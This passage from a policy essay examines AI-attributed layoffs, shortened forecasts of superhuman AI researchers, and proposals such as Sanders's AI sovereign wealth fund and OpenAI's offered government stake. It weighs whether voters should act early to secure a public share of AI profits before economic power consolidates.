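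According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 0.12% of the American labour force. If the total doubled every year, it would pass half of the workforce in about nine years. The count leaves out people whom companies never hired or didn't replace, but it may include cuts that some firms blamed on AI and would have made anyway. The monthly figures don't suggest steady doubling either, since employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May and only 1,265 in October.

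Some of the damage may last. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman's economists found displaced workers aged 35 and older were suffering most. Older Americans vote more than younger ones, so politicians may notice these workers' losses sooner than those of graduates who can't find a first job.

#### Forecasts

Some forecasters expect the calm to end soon. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able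 to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The next American presidential election is in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. If the faster forecast is right, AI that could do every office job will have existed for at least ten months before voters can choose a president with that in mind. Many of those jobs might still exist on election day, because workplaces take time to adopt AI. Only 25% of American workplaces used it when Goldman published its December count. But if consolidation depends on what the best systems can do, that delay won't protect the power of the vote.

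The forecast depends heavily on one estimate. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

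AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. New evidence could push the date back just as quickly. A legislature can't time a law to a forecast that changes by a year or more within a few months, so it has to decide without knowing which date is right.

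#### Bills and offers

Several proposals would give the public a stake before most people lose anything. The largest is Sanders's bill to transfer half the shares of big AI companies to a public fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, forbids the fund to sell its shares, and lets Congress spend 5% of the shares' average market value each year. Sanders expects the first yearly dividend to be about $1,000 a person.

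That figure fits the fund announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for every American. But Sanders wants the money to come from company dividends. If the fund owned half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion, and he concedes that many of them don't make a profit.

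OpenAI has offered far less. In July it was in early talks about giving the American government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). At the valuations behind Sanders's figure, 5% stakes in all the companies would together be worth $700 billion and, under the same spending rule, pay each American about $100 a year. Such stakes could lead to more sharing, but they could also let the companies argue that they had already shared their wealth.

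The Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, as Roll Call noted in June. Democrats won control in November, but the bill expires with the old Congress, and Trump could veto a new version until January 2029. He might accept something smaller, since in June he spoke of government stakes that would make the American public "a partner" in AI.

### Should voters commit now or wait?

Workers can still win concessions by striking. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, and American dockworkers who struck in 2024 won protection against fully automated equipment, as Dorrell describes. Neither group would have much leverage if machines already did its work. These contracts also protect only particular jobs for a few years and give nobody else a share of AI's profits. To win a national tax or fund, workers would have to use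 that leverage on behalf of people outside their own industries.

Norway and Alaska also acted early, claiming a public share before most of their oil money arrived, when nobody yet depended on the income they were giving away. In the case of AI, Trammell and Ho argue that technology will keep adding ways to give people control over machines, but that the political chance to use them may shrink.

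Opponents can reply that nobody knows how much redistribution people will need. Dorrell cites work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines learn to do everything. A heavy tax adopted in case wages collapse could discourage investment if they keep rising instead, and leave less to share. The government might also tax something that stops earning money, or buy AI shares just before their price falls.

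A share of profits answers part of this objection, because it adjusts to the outcome. If the public owns 5% of a company, the other owners give up little if AI disappoints, and the public's part grows a hundredfold if profits do, without another vote. Congress could also pass a tax today that would start only if labour's share of income fell below, say, 50%. But as the share approached that threshold, owners would have a strong incentive to dispute the statistics and to seek a repeal before the tax began.

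Acting too early would cost less than waiting too long. Suppose early action wastes 1% of national income if AI's effects turn out to be modest, while waiting costs the majority the equivalent of 50% if the elite consolidates its power first. Acting early is then worthwhile if the chance of consolidation is above about 2%, or about 4% if the early law has only an even chance of surviving and working. These costs are guesses, but waiting makes sense only for someone who thinks consolidation is very unlikely or early action is very expensive.

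Early action could do great harm if it gave the government too much power. Under Sanders's bill, a board of seven people, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund and its voting shares in every large AI company. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful AI projects. But a president with a loyal Senate could use the board to take control of the industry, which might cause consolidation instead of preventing it. A fund without voting rights would avoid this danger, but it couldn't make the companies pay dividends.

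A small tax on AI profits or shares would carry less risk and could still save years when a larger one was needed, as the income tax did once the United States went to war. Officials would learn to collect it, courts would settle the legal disputes, and voters would get used to the payments. The owners can also see that a small tax would make a larger one easier. Opponents of both Californian measures warned that a narrow tax would be only the first step, and they would be right about a small AI tax. The majority would also need to keep the power to raise the rate later.
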